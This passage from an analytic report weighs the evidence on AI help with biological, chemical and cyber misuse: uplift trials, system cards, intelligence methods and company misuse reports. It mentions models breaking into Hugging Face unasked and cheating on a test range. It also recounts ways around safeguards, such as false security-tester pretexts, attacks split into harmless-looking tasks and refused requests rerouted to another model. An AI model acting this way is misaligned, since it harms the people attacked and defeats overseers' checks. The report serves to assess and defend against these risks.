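Most participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was released during the trial. A leading model from late 2026 might do much better, particularly at assembling DNA, where the mistakes involved sequences and materials rather than manual technique. Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology systems released since the trial make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

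The result does not carry over to trained people either. A biologist who has grown cells for years does not need help growing them, and would notice a wrong sequence sooner. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior experience changed the models' effect and found no sign that it did, but every participant was a novice, so they compared only people with very little experience and people with slightly more.

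Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The laboratory was already set up and stocked with the right materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Other features made it harder. Participants worked alone, could study only during sessions, and had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker could take a year and recruit a friend with the missing skill.

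### Other trials

The same generation of models helped novices far more with tasks on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices difficult written questions and programming tasks, with or without models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the expert average. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests with an expert baseline. Across all the tests, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the success rates is about 3.4.

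The written test results come from only ten people, who each answered many questions over two months. Some participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, which most novices lack. The experts they beat worked without models, so the study does not show how a novice with a model compares with a virologist who has one.

The model group lost its advantage in one long virology task, scoring 53% to the internet group's 58%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the step where models help most, finding the right source, although they also admit that they left out part of the instructions by mistake. If they are right, someone who happened to find the paper with a search engine would do about as well on such a task as someone using a model.

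The two studies used several of the same models, and both recruited novices, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why help was large in one study and hard to detect in the other. The more likely explanation is that answering a question differs from carrying out the work. Even in the computer-based tasks, novices often did worse than the models alone, because they did not know how to use the models well or when to defer to them. If people learn to use models better, or if the software does more of the work unprompted, novices could benefit more even if the models' knowledge of biology does not improve.

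Developers' own trials are smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Institute found no human uplift trials by six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Zhang and colleagues, the notable uplift in Anthropic's trials was one reason for the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

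In a later Anthropic trial, people used models to write a virology protocol, and graders counted the critical failures. *Section 2*, an independent summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures with that model, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so either progress was uneven or the trial was too small to reliably measure a difference of one failure. The drop from 5.6 to 4.3 may also be too small for the trial to measure reliably.

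### How Anthropic reaches "CB-1 but not CB-2"

Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each new model, a long document that describes its tests. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two capability thresholds. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and its Mythos models as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

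The case for "not CB-2" rests mostly on expert opinion. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts tried to use the model for dangerous work and rated how much it helped. The median rating was 2 out of 4, a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. In a second exercise, participants drew up plans for a biological catastrophe, and expert graders judged none of the plans to be both credible and heavily dependent on the model's help. *CB Threat Models*, from the same independent summary, lists the weaknesses that counted against the model, which favoured needlessly complicated designs and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones.

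The judgement has since become harder. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. CB-2 concerns such attackers, so the decision depended on whether the model could replace a team's specialists or only help the team a great deal. No test score marks that difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report.

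Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, to work on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without it. However, no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still rated its ideas as more original than they were.

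The 15 days are the graders' guess at what would have happened without the model, and the 27 participants were guessing too. A comparison group of similar teams working without the model would have tested both guesses. Given how wrong the experts were in the laboratory trial, that test would be worth the expense. The feasibility scores are also opinions, but they are about work the graders could examine directly.

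Some reliance on opinion is unavoidable because there can be no answer key for a weapon that does not exist. Senior scientists judge whether research plans are sensible for a living. However, outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed the conclusion. The blogger agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks Anthropic to explain what higher score would have met the threshold. If the company named one before the next trial, for example a feasibility score of 6 from most graders, readers could check the conclusion against it.

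### Chemistry

Evaluators have studied chemical weapons much less than biological ones. In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, osint4cbrne complains that safety testers look at biology and assume that chemistry is close enough. But a pathogen can spread from person to person, whereas the harm from most chemicals is limited by how much somebody makes and releases, as the discussion of *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* points out. Quantity may therefore be the limiting step for a chemist, and a model that explains how to make a gram does not necessarily help anyone make a tonne.

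Models have been good at answering written chemistry questions for some time. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions on which OpenAI's o1 scored twice as high as the best of 19 human specialists. The models did worse on questions about safety and on problems that require picturing a molecule in three dimensions.

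In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with CAISSI, the US testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions that experts chose and people with doctoral-level training reviewed. The questions are realistic and could serve a good purpose or a bad one. Scale keeps them private so that models cannot learn the answers beforehand. About 30 leading models typically answered half of them correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

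FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say how alarming 67% is. Scale presents the test as a way to measure how much a novice gains from a model, but the test cannot show that because the models answer the questions alone. DualChem may be more useful as a test of safeguards. The models' ratings of each question's danger differed significantly from the experts', and the models mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as open to misuse. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

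### Do models mainly help novices or experts?

Zhang and colleagues believe that models are widening the circle of people who could attempt biological misuse. Knowledge that used to take years of training is now available to anyone who can type a question, and there are far more novices than virologists. Most participants also showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. (That is less striking than it sounds, since the Virology Capabilities Test, for one, leaves out the openly hazardous questions that safeguards ought to catch.)

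The opposing view is that AI help is most useful to people who know how to use it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask a precise question, spot a wrong answer and fit a good one into work they already understand. The expert teams in Anthropic's trials apparently saved weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked users whose work could support biological weapons development, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* described those users as scientists.

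Much of the disagreement is about the limiting step. Models help novices most if people fail because they lack knowledge, but they help people who already have laboratory skill if the failures happen in the lab work. Both sides can also be right, because one may be talking about relative gains and the other about the number of successful attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, and a trained team's from 5% to 7.5%. The novice's chance grows fivefold and the team's by half. But with 1,000 novices and 10 teams trying, the model adds 0.04 expected successes among the novices and 0.25 among the teams. With 10,000 novices, it adds 0.4 among the novices, more than among the teams. Biologists can estimate the chances of success, but they do not know how many people of each kind would try.

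The evidence is also uneven. The best-designed studies test novices, and they show large gains on written tasks but small, uncertain gains in the laboratory. The evidence on experts consists largely of ratings and estimates without a comparison group, even though the developer with the most published trials now worries more about experts. A trial with trained biologists who are new to virology would help fill this gap.

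Whether the threat comes from novices or trained scientists affects which safeguards make sense. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the widely available version of Anthropic's newest model blocks most biology research tasks, while organisations that pass a check can apply for a version with looser limits. This is a sensible way to stop novices, but a trained scientist with bad intentions may have the credentials the check requires.

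### Who chooses and pays the experts, and how long it takes

Few people have the expertise, and they often work on the same studies. Jasper Götting was first author on the Virology Capabilities Test, co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' study, and sat on the adjudication committee for Hong and colleagues' study. This is not improper, but it makes the three sources of evidence less independent than they seem. If this small group shares a blind spot, another study by the same people is unlikely to reveal it.

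Developers also pay for much of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Staff of six AI developers helped design and run the trial. The researchers took good precautions: they registered the main outcome in advance, the people who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from, and the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers did lower the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group.

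System cards offer less protection, since the developer usually picks the experts, writes their instructions and decides what to publish. Outside testers help, and Anthropic's February 2026 system card includes a round of expert testing with the US government's centre. But limited access can hinder their work. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an unreleased model on a protein-design task, the model refused so many requests that the analysis was limited. Such refusals are a good sign for the safeguards, but they keep testers from measuring the model's underlying ability.

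Some results stay secret for good reason, because a detailed account of where a model helped with a weapon would help somebody build one. The advisory board for the laboratory trial had to weigh the risks of publication before it approved the paper. But a company could give the same reason for hiding a result that is merely embarrassing, and readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether the reason is real. An outside expert with permission to read the full report has to check whether the redactions are justified.

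Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the novices started work in June 2025, and planning the trial took additional time. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and two months later it was reporting on Mythos Preview. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would release very few models, but if it relied on old trials, it would be using results from a different model than the one it was releasing.

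Smaller trials that test only the limiting step would be quicker. For the novices in Boston, that would mean assembling the DNA and producing the virus, with a new model and the same written goals, but without the cell culture, which most of them managed. Hong and colleagues also recommend recording how far each participant gets, not only whether they finish, which would reveal partial progress that a count of nine successes leaves out.

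## What intelligence and security agencies contribute

Intelligence agencies try to find out whether any trained team is working on a biological weapon. Biologists can estimate how often such a team would succeed, but they do not know whether one is at work. The agencies intercept messages, recruit informants inside governments and armed groups, study satellite pictures and examine the traces that hackers leave. The law lets few other institutions use these methods.

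### What the agencies know that companies do not

For a given threat scenario, an agency can ask who wants to cause the harm, what they can already do, and what they have tried. The answers help it judge whether a model would give those people anything new.

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorted attackers into three groups by skill and estimated how much AI would help each group with each part of an attack by 2025. It expected the least skilled group to gain the most help with deceptive messages, and no group to get more than a little help with moving through a network after a break-in. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could move through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, so the estimate for that part of an attack was soon out of date, even if it was right for the period it covered.

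Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI companies lack the classified intelligence needed to understand hostile states and armed groups, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users and their knowledge of the models. They say safety work therefore concentrates on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states, organised groups, chemical weapons and explosives. They recommend partnerships in which people with security clearances examine both kinds of evidence together.

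Hersman and Nelson are right about the gap between what companies and agencies know. A company might notice an account asking careful questions about export controls on laboratory equipment but be unable to tell whether the user is a student or a buyer for a weapons programme. An agency may know the buyer's name without knowing that he has an account. Hersman and Nelson are less convincing when they suggest that developers have retreated from safety commitments partly for lack of classified data. They give no evidence for this, and commercial competition is a simpler explanation.

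They also describe a White House briefing in 2023 to which Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if somebody assembled them properly. He said that a chatbot had given him the recipe. This was evidence about capability, but it didn't show whether anyone hostile was attempting the same thing.

### How analysts build an assessment

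An analyst starts with a question precise enough to have an answer, such as whether a named group will try to acquire a certain weapon before the end of 2027. The analyst then checks each source, asking how an informant knows what he reports, whether he could be lying, and whether two reports that seem to agree came from the same person.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, recommended in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that analysts list every plausible explanation and look for evidence against each. Evidence that fits all of them equally well does not help analysts choose between them, however alarming it looks.

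Suppose an extremist group buys laboratory equipment, which it might use to build a weapon, make drugs or resell. In this example, with invented figures, analysts had put the chance that the group was working on a weapon at 2% before the purchase. They judge the purchase to be three times as likely if the group is working on a weapon as if it is not. The odds therefore rise from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of about 6%. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise the odds to 18:98, or about 16%. If the second informant heard the story from the first, the probability would stay at about 6%.

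The analyst then has to put the result into words, and the same words can mean different odds to different people. In 1951 US intelligence officers wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officers responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The US and UK governments now attach numbers to such words, the US in Intelligence Community Directive 203 and the UK in the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

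| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
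| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The same word can mean different things in the United States and Britain. An American "unlikely" can mean a probability as high as 45%, which a British analyst would call a "realistic possibility". The British phrase means nearly even odds, though it sounds weaker.

Confidence describes how good the evidence is, usually as high, moderate or low, and is separate from probability. An analyst can be highly confident that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might put a 50% chance on a group having a secret laboratory, but with low confidence, because the only evidence is one defector's story and a single new report could change the estimate completely. The US directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

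### Two statements about encryption on one day

Officials had to make this kind of assessment in public in December 2026, when they judged that new AI discoveries were no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Much of the internet's encryption relies on RSA and similar methods. RSA is secure because nobody knows a fast way to find the two prime factors of a very large number. A big enough quantum computer could find them, though no one is publicly known to have built one. The US standards agency NIST has therefore published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

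On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on the mathematics behind these two replacements. The company said that the method could not break them in practice, but that it was now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It said that these discoveries and quantum computing together presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It told the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that these systems handle intelligence,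 military command, weapons and classified data. On the same day the NSA signed the calmer joint statement with CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, and the National Cyber Director's office.

The NSA signed both the joint statement and the advice to operators, and the two are consistent, although ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* told readers that the government saw no immediate threat but "its own NSA disagrees". Steve Povolny, an executive at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the two were "answering different questions". The joint statement was about whether attackers could break well-made encryption now, and the advice was about information that has to stay secret for decades.

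An attacker can copy an encrypted message today, store it, and read it when a method becomes available. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. No test of an AI model could have established that, and it changes what "immediate" means for anyone with long-lived secrets. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has put the reasoning into a simple rule. An organisation already has a problem if

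years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until somebody can break it.

A threat that is 30 years away can be a good reason to start work now. Suppose a defence ministry has files that must stay secret for 25 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and expects its current encryption to be broken in 30 years. A file it sends just before finishing the replacement must stay secret until year 33, so anyone who stored the encrypted copy could read it during the last three years it needs to be secret. If the ministry waits five years before starting, that period grows to eight years.

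Replacement is slow partly because some cryptography is built into equipment. Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new software, and the component that checks it may be impossible to update. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that buying such equipment without quantum-resistant protection could create "persistent vulnerabilities" and force costly replacement. An attacker who learned to forge those signatures in 2040 could put malicious software on a device bought in 2027.

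The timing also has an ordinary explanation. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and Otto notes that this rule was 30 days from taking effect. Otto writes that a June executive order moved the wider federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin write that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

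### What cryptographers said

Anthropic showed its results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of outside experts, before publishing them. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* relays what five members told Fortune about the published research. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said that running the attack would take an unrealistic amount of computing resources. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM expected researchers to improve the attack, but saw a very large gap between theory and practice. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warned against stopping work to replace older methods such as RSA, because those need far fewer quantum resources to break. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT suggested combining several systems, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data.

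The NCSC agreed with them about the published attack, which it said needed processing "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". None of these experts was assessing the discoveries that the companies had reported privately to the US government.

Heuer's method helps judge whether there was a second, secret discovery, even with only public evidence. One explanation is that a company had weakened RSA or another older cryptographic method. Another is that the NSA was reacting to Anthropic's paper, and a third is that it was mostly reacting to its own deadline and a week of rumours.

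The NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural, although only Anthropic had just published. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "a big deal" that he could not yet fully describe, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*. Both facts suggest an undisclosed finding. The NSA also advised adopting the very algorithms that Anthropic's paper concerned, which would be odd if that paper were its only worry. But Matishak and Martin report that the NSA still accepts a larger version of RSA, with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. It would be strange to accept that if somebody had found a fast way to break RSA. So there probably was an undisclosed finding, and it probably fell well short of a practical break.

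### How the wording caused confusion

People were alarmed before the agencies spoke. On 24 November the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" of a fast way to break RSA, though he did not know how much to believe them. He later struck the comment out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* describes how an app developer then posted a similar rumour on X, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard it too. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the NCSC, called the AI companies' silence "a clown show".

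The official wording left the scope and timing of the threat unclear. Denying an "immediate and widespread" threat did not rule out one that was immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away. The NSA gave no date for its "significant threat", and neither statement named an algorithm. Futurism ran the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, though in the article Tangermann (2026) acknowledged that no company had announced such a breakthrough. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

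The probability scale would have helped. The agencies could have written that it was very unlikely that anyone could read ordinary encrypted web traffic before 2030, and then stated their confidence separately. (This example is invented, and the US directive covers intelligence reports, not press statements.) They had a reason to be vague, because attackers who learn which algorithm is weakened know where to look. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But a date and a probability would have revealed much less than the name of an algorithm.

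The British government said more plainly that there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption, and a spokesperson for the prime minister added that nobody had compromised any data, Arab News reports. The public only had to keep their devices up to date.

### The UK's forecast for AI and cyberattacks to 2027

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) uses the yardstick's terms for most of its main judgements, so later readers can check them:

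- AI will "almost certainly" (95% or more) continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, so that attacks become more frequent and intense.
- It is "highly likely" (80–90%) that more states and other groups will get access to AI-enabled tools for breaking into networks.
- There is a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences do not keep up.
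- Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish are "unlikely" (25–35%) before 2027, and skilled people will have to stay involved.

The last judgement has held up least well. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face without being asked to, and GPT-6.2 Astra has completed every run on the "Zero Energy" range. But the range is a simulation, and the NCSC probably had hostile hackers in mind rather than models cheating on a test. Even if the Hugging Face break-in counts, it does not prove the forecast wrong, since about 30% of events given a 30% chance should happen. The break-in favours a forecaster who said 70% over one who said 30% by about 2.3 to 1, which is a reason to adjust the estimate but only a weak reason to distrust the forecasters.

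The first judgement is much harder to check. The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Most of the later year came before the May 2025 forecast, so the rise is a better test of the NCSC's January 2024 assessment, which also predicted more attacks. But testing a forecast that AI will increase attacks requires measuring AI's part in them, and the count does not show how many of the extra attacks involved AI.

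Peter Haigh's warning about cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier would also apply to this forecast, even though his own organisation made it. His newer judgement about break-ins at British companies is harder to score, because he used the phrase "perhaps likely" and the yardstick gives a range only for "likely" on its own.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

The best-known error of this kind, the US assessment of Iraq's weapons, began with ambiguous signs of capability. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for the president and Congress, that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and in some areas expanding them. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles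 Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

Part of the nuclear case rested on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, thought they were probably for something else, and the State Department's analysts agreed. The purchase fitted both explanations, and the majority overruled the experts. The tubes turned out to be for ordinary artillery rockets.

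The biological case relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who told German intelligence about mobile weapons laboratories. American analysts depended on German accounts of what he had said, and he later admitted making it up. For chemical weapons, analysts saw more suspicious activity at Iraqi depots in satellite pictures from 2002. The commission pointed out that the United States had also started photographing those sites more often, which may have explained the increase. Similarly, an AI company that improves its monitoring can report more misuse even if misuse hasn't increased.

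The analysts had reasons to be suspicious. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors had found a nuclear programme that was further along than the agencies had believed. Having missed one hidden programme, the analysts tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, so almost nothing Iraq did could have changed their minds.

Both governments changed their methods afterwards. The US reforms led to a directive on analytic standards, which requires analysts to consider alternative explanations. Britain created the post of professional head of intelligence analysis after its own inquiry.

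### Other limits

Agencies know most about attackers who act often. Hackers break into networks every day, but very few groups have ever tried to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon, so agencies have few cases to learn from. If a certain kind of attack hasn't happened for 20 years, the true rate could still be about one every seven years, since a given 20-year period would pass without an attack about 5% of the time at that rate. Agencies can also miss a group altogether. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo experimented with biological agents before it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and US Senate investigators later found that American intelligence had paid it almost no attention.

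Secrecy makes errors harder to catch. The public version of the 2002 estimate left out many of the doubts in the classified one, so outsiders could not see how weak some of the evidence was. Agreement between governments is also less reassuring than it looks. ExecutiveGov describes a joint statement on frontier AI issued in 2026 by the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. These countries share much of their intelligence, so their agencies' judgements are not fully independent.

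Some agencies also want to use the abilities they assess. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption* notes that US intelligence agencies, too, store encrypted data, hoping to read it later. In 2014 NIST withdrew its support for a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents suggested that the agency had built a weakness into it. An AI model that finds flaws in software or encryption is valuable to such an agency while the flaws stay secret, yet the NSA's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models.

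A report from December shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge these motives. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that people familiar with the matter told the New York Times the NSA had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed this. If it is true, the NSA may have wanted to keep a dangerous discovery from hostile states, to have it first, or both.

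The NSA's public advice on encryption is easier to trust than its private requests. The agency tells operators of classified US systems to use the same lattice-based standards it recommends to others, so a hidden weakness would put US government secrets at risk. Cryptographers outside government can also attack those standards and publish what they find.

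## What police and company misuse reports contribute

Police and AI developers publish more about individual attackers than intelligence agencies, which seldom disclose what they know. Court records and reports on banned accounts describe particular people who used a model, what they wanted from it and how far they got.

Misuse reports show how people who intend harm use AI. Tests cannot show this, because the evaluator chooses the task and nobody involved wants to hurt anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on users the company had banned, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. The case shows that the group had the intent,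 some hardware and a way past some of the safeguards, but probably still had no working weapon.

### Where the evidence comes from

Criminal investigations produce the most detailed records because police can seize phones, question suspects and demand account data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

Police also know what the user went on to do. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and Florida investigators later opened a criminal probe into ChatGPT's role. According to Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, chat logs show that the alleged gunman asked whether a shooting at the university would make the news and, just before the killings, asked a practical question about his weapon. The logs don't show that he needed the model, since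 a search engine might have answered the same question.

Prosecutions are slow, and a fraud indictment need not mention that a chatbot wrote the messages, so police agencies also pool their cases into general assessments. Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes one on serious and organised crime every four years, and in the 2025 edition it described AI as accelerating such crime. Britain's National Crime Agency publishes a similar assessment. These assessments cover crimes committed with any tool, including AI models that no company monitors, but they describe trends better than they measure AI's contribution.

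AI developers see users' conversations with their models, sometimes while an attack is under way, but they rarely see the victim's network or what the user did with the answers.

### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely by Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of this kind. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state, though intelligence agencies are better placed to make that judgement.

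The operators picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then surveyed the networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack programs, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. The operators had to approve the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of what to take.

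Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, number and pattern of its requests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. The percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important that work was. Although the campaign was highly automated, people still chose the victims and made the main decisions.

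Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, about one attempt in six succeeded, but nobody knows how the same team would have done without Claude. Claude also made the work harder at times. Its output included passwords that did not work and described public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Outside researchers disputed the report. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes wider doubts about whether the attack was as automated and unprecedented as the company claimed.

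Beaumont was right about the indicators. Without them, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for what happened, and Anthropic also used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence. His point about the techniques is a weaker criticism. Anthropic itself says the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. If anybody could already get the tools, attackers were probably short of skilled people to use them on many networks at once, and Claude supplied that labour. The dispute over how automated the attack was is harder to settle, because most of the evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

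### What the 2026 reports add

A month before the GTG-1002 report, OpenAI reported no evidence that attackers were getting new offensive capabilities from its models, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). The two companies' findings are compatible, since attackers can do familiar things much faster without gaining new capabilities.

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. One French-speaking hacktivist, running Claude on stolen access keys, broke into political organisations and took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions. Anthropic believes that a year earlier campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators. This opinion fits the explanation that attackers had lacked labour more than tools.

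In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection. But a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage did not need to evade detection on the first try. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer did. This gets past automatic scanners, though not necessarily past staff who are watching the network.

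Outsiders can check this report better than the one on GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the groups, and Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July.

OpenAI's February 2026 report partly covers more ordinary crime, including a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men that, by OpenAI's account, probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month (Sophia, Reuters, 2026). Misuse reports are good evidence about harms like this because the crime happens often and its victims can be counted. The report also covers a failed attempt at misuse, in which ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

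The biological cases are much harder to interpret. Anthropic describes five, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of them meant harm. One platform let dozens of researchers use Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. In another case, a researcher planning risky work on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because safeguards on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. It also examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

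These cases are better evidence about safeguards than about weapons. They show that some safeguards held and that determined users looked for ways around them. But even a complete record of a conversation may not reveal whether the user was a vaccine researcher or a weapons researcher, because both may ask the same questions.

### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

A company that finds a worrying conversation also has to decide whether to report it. On 10 February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

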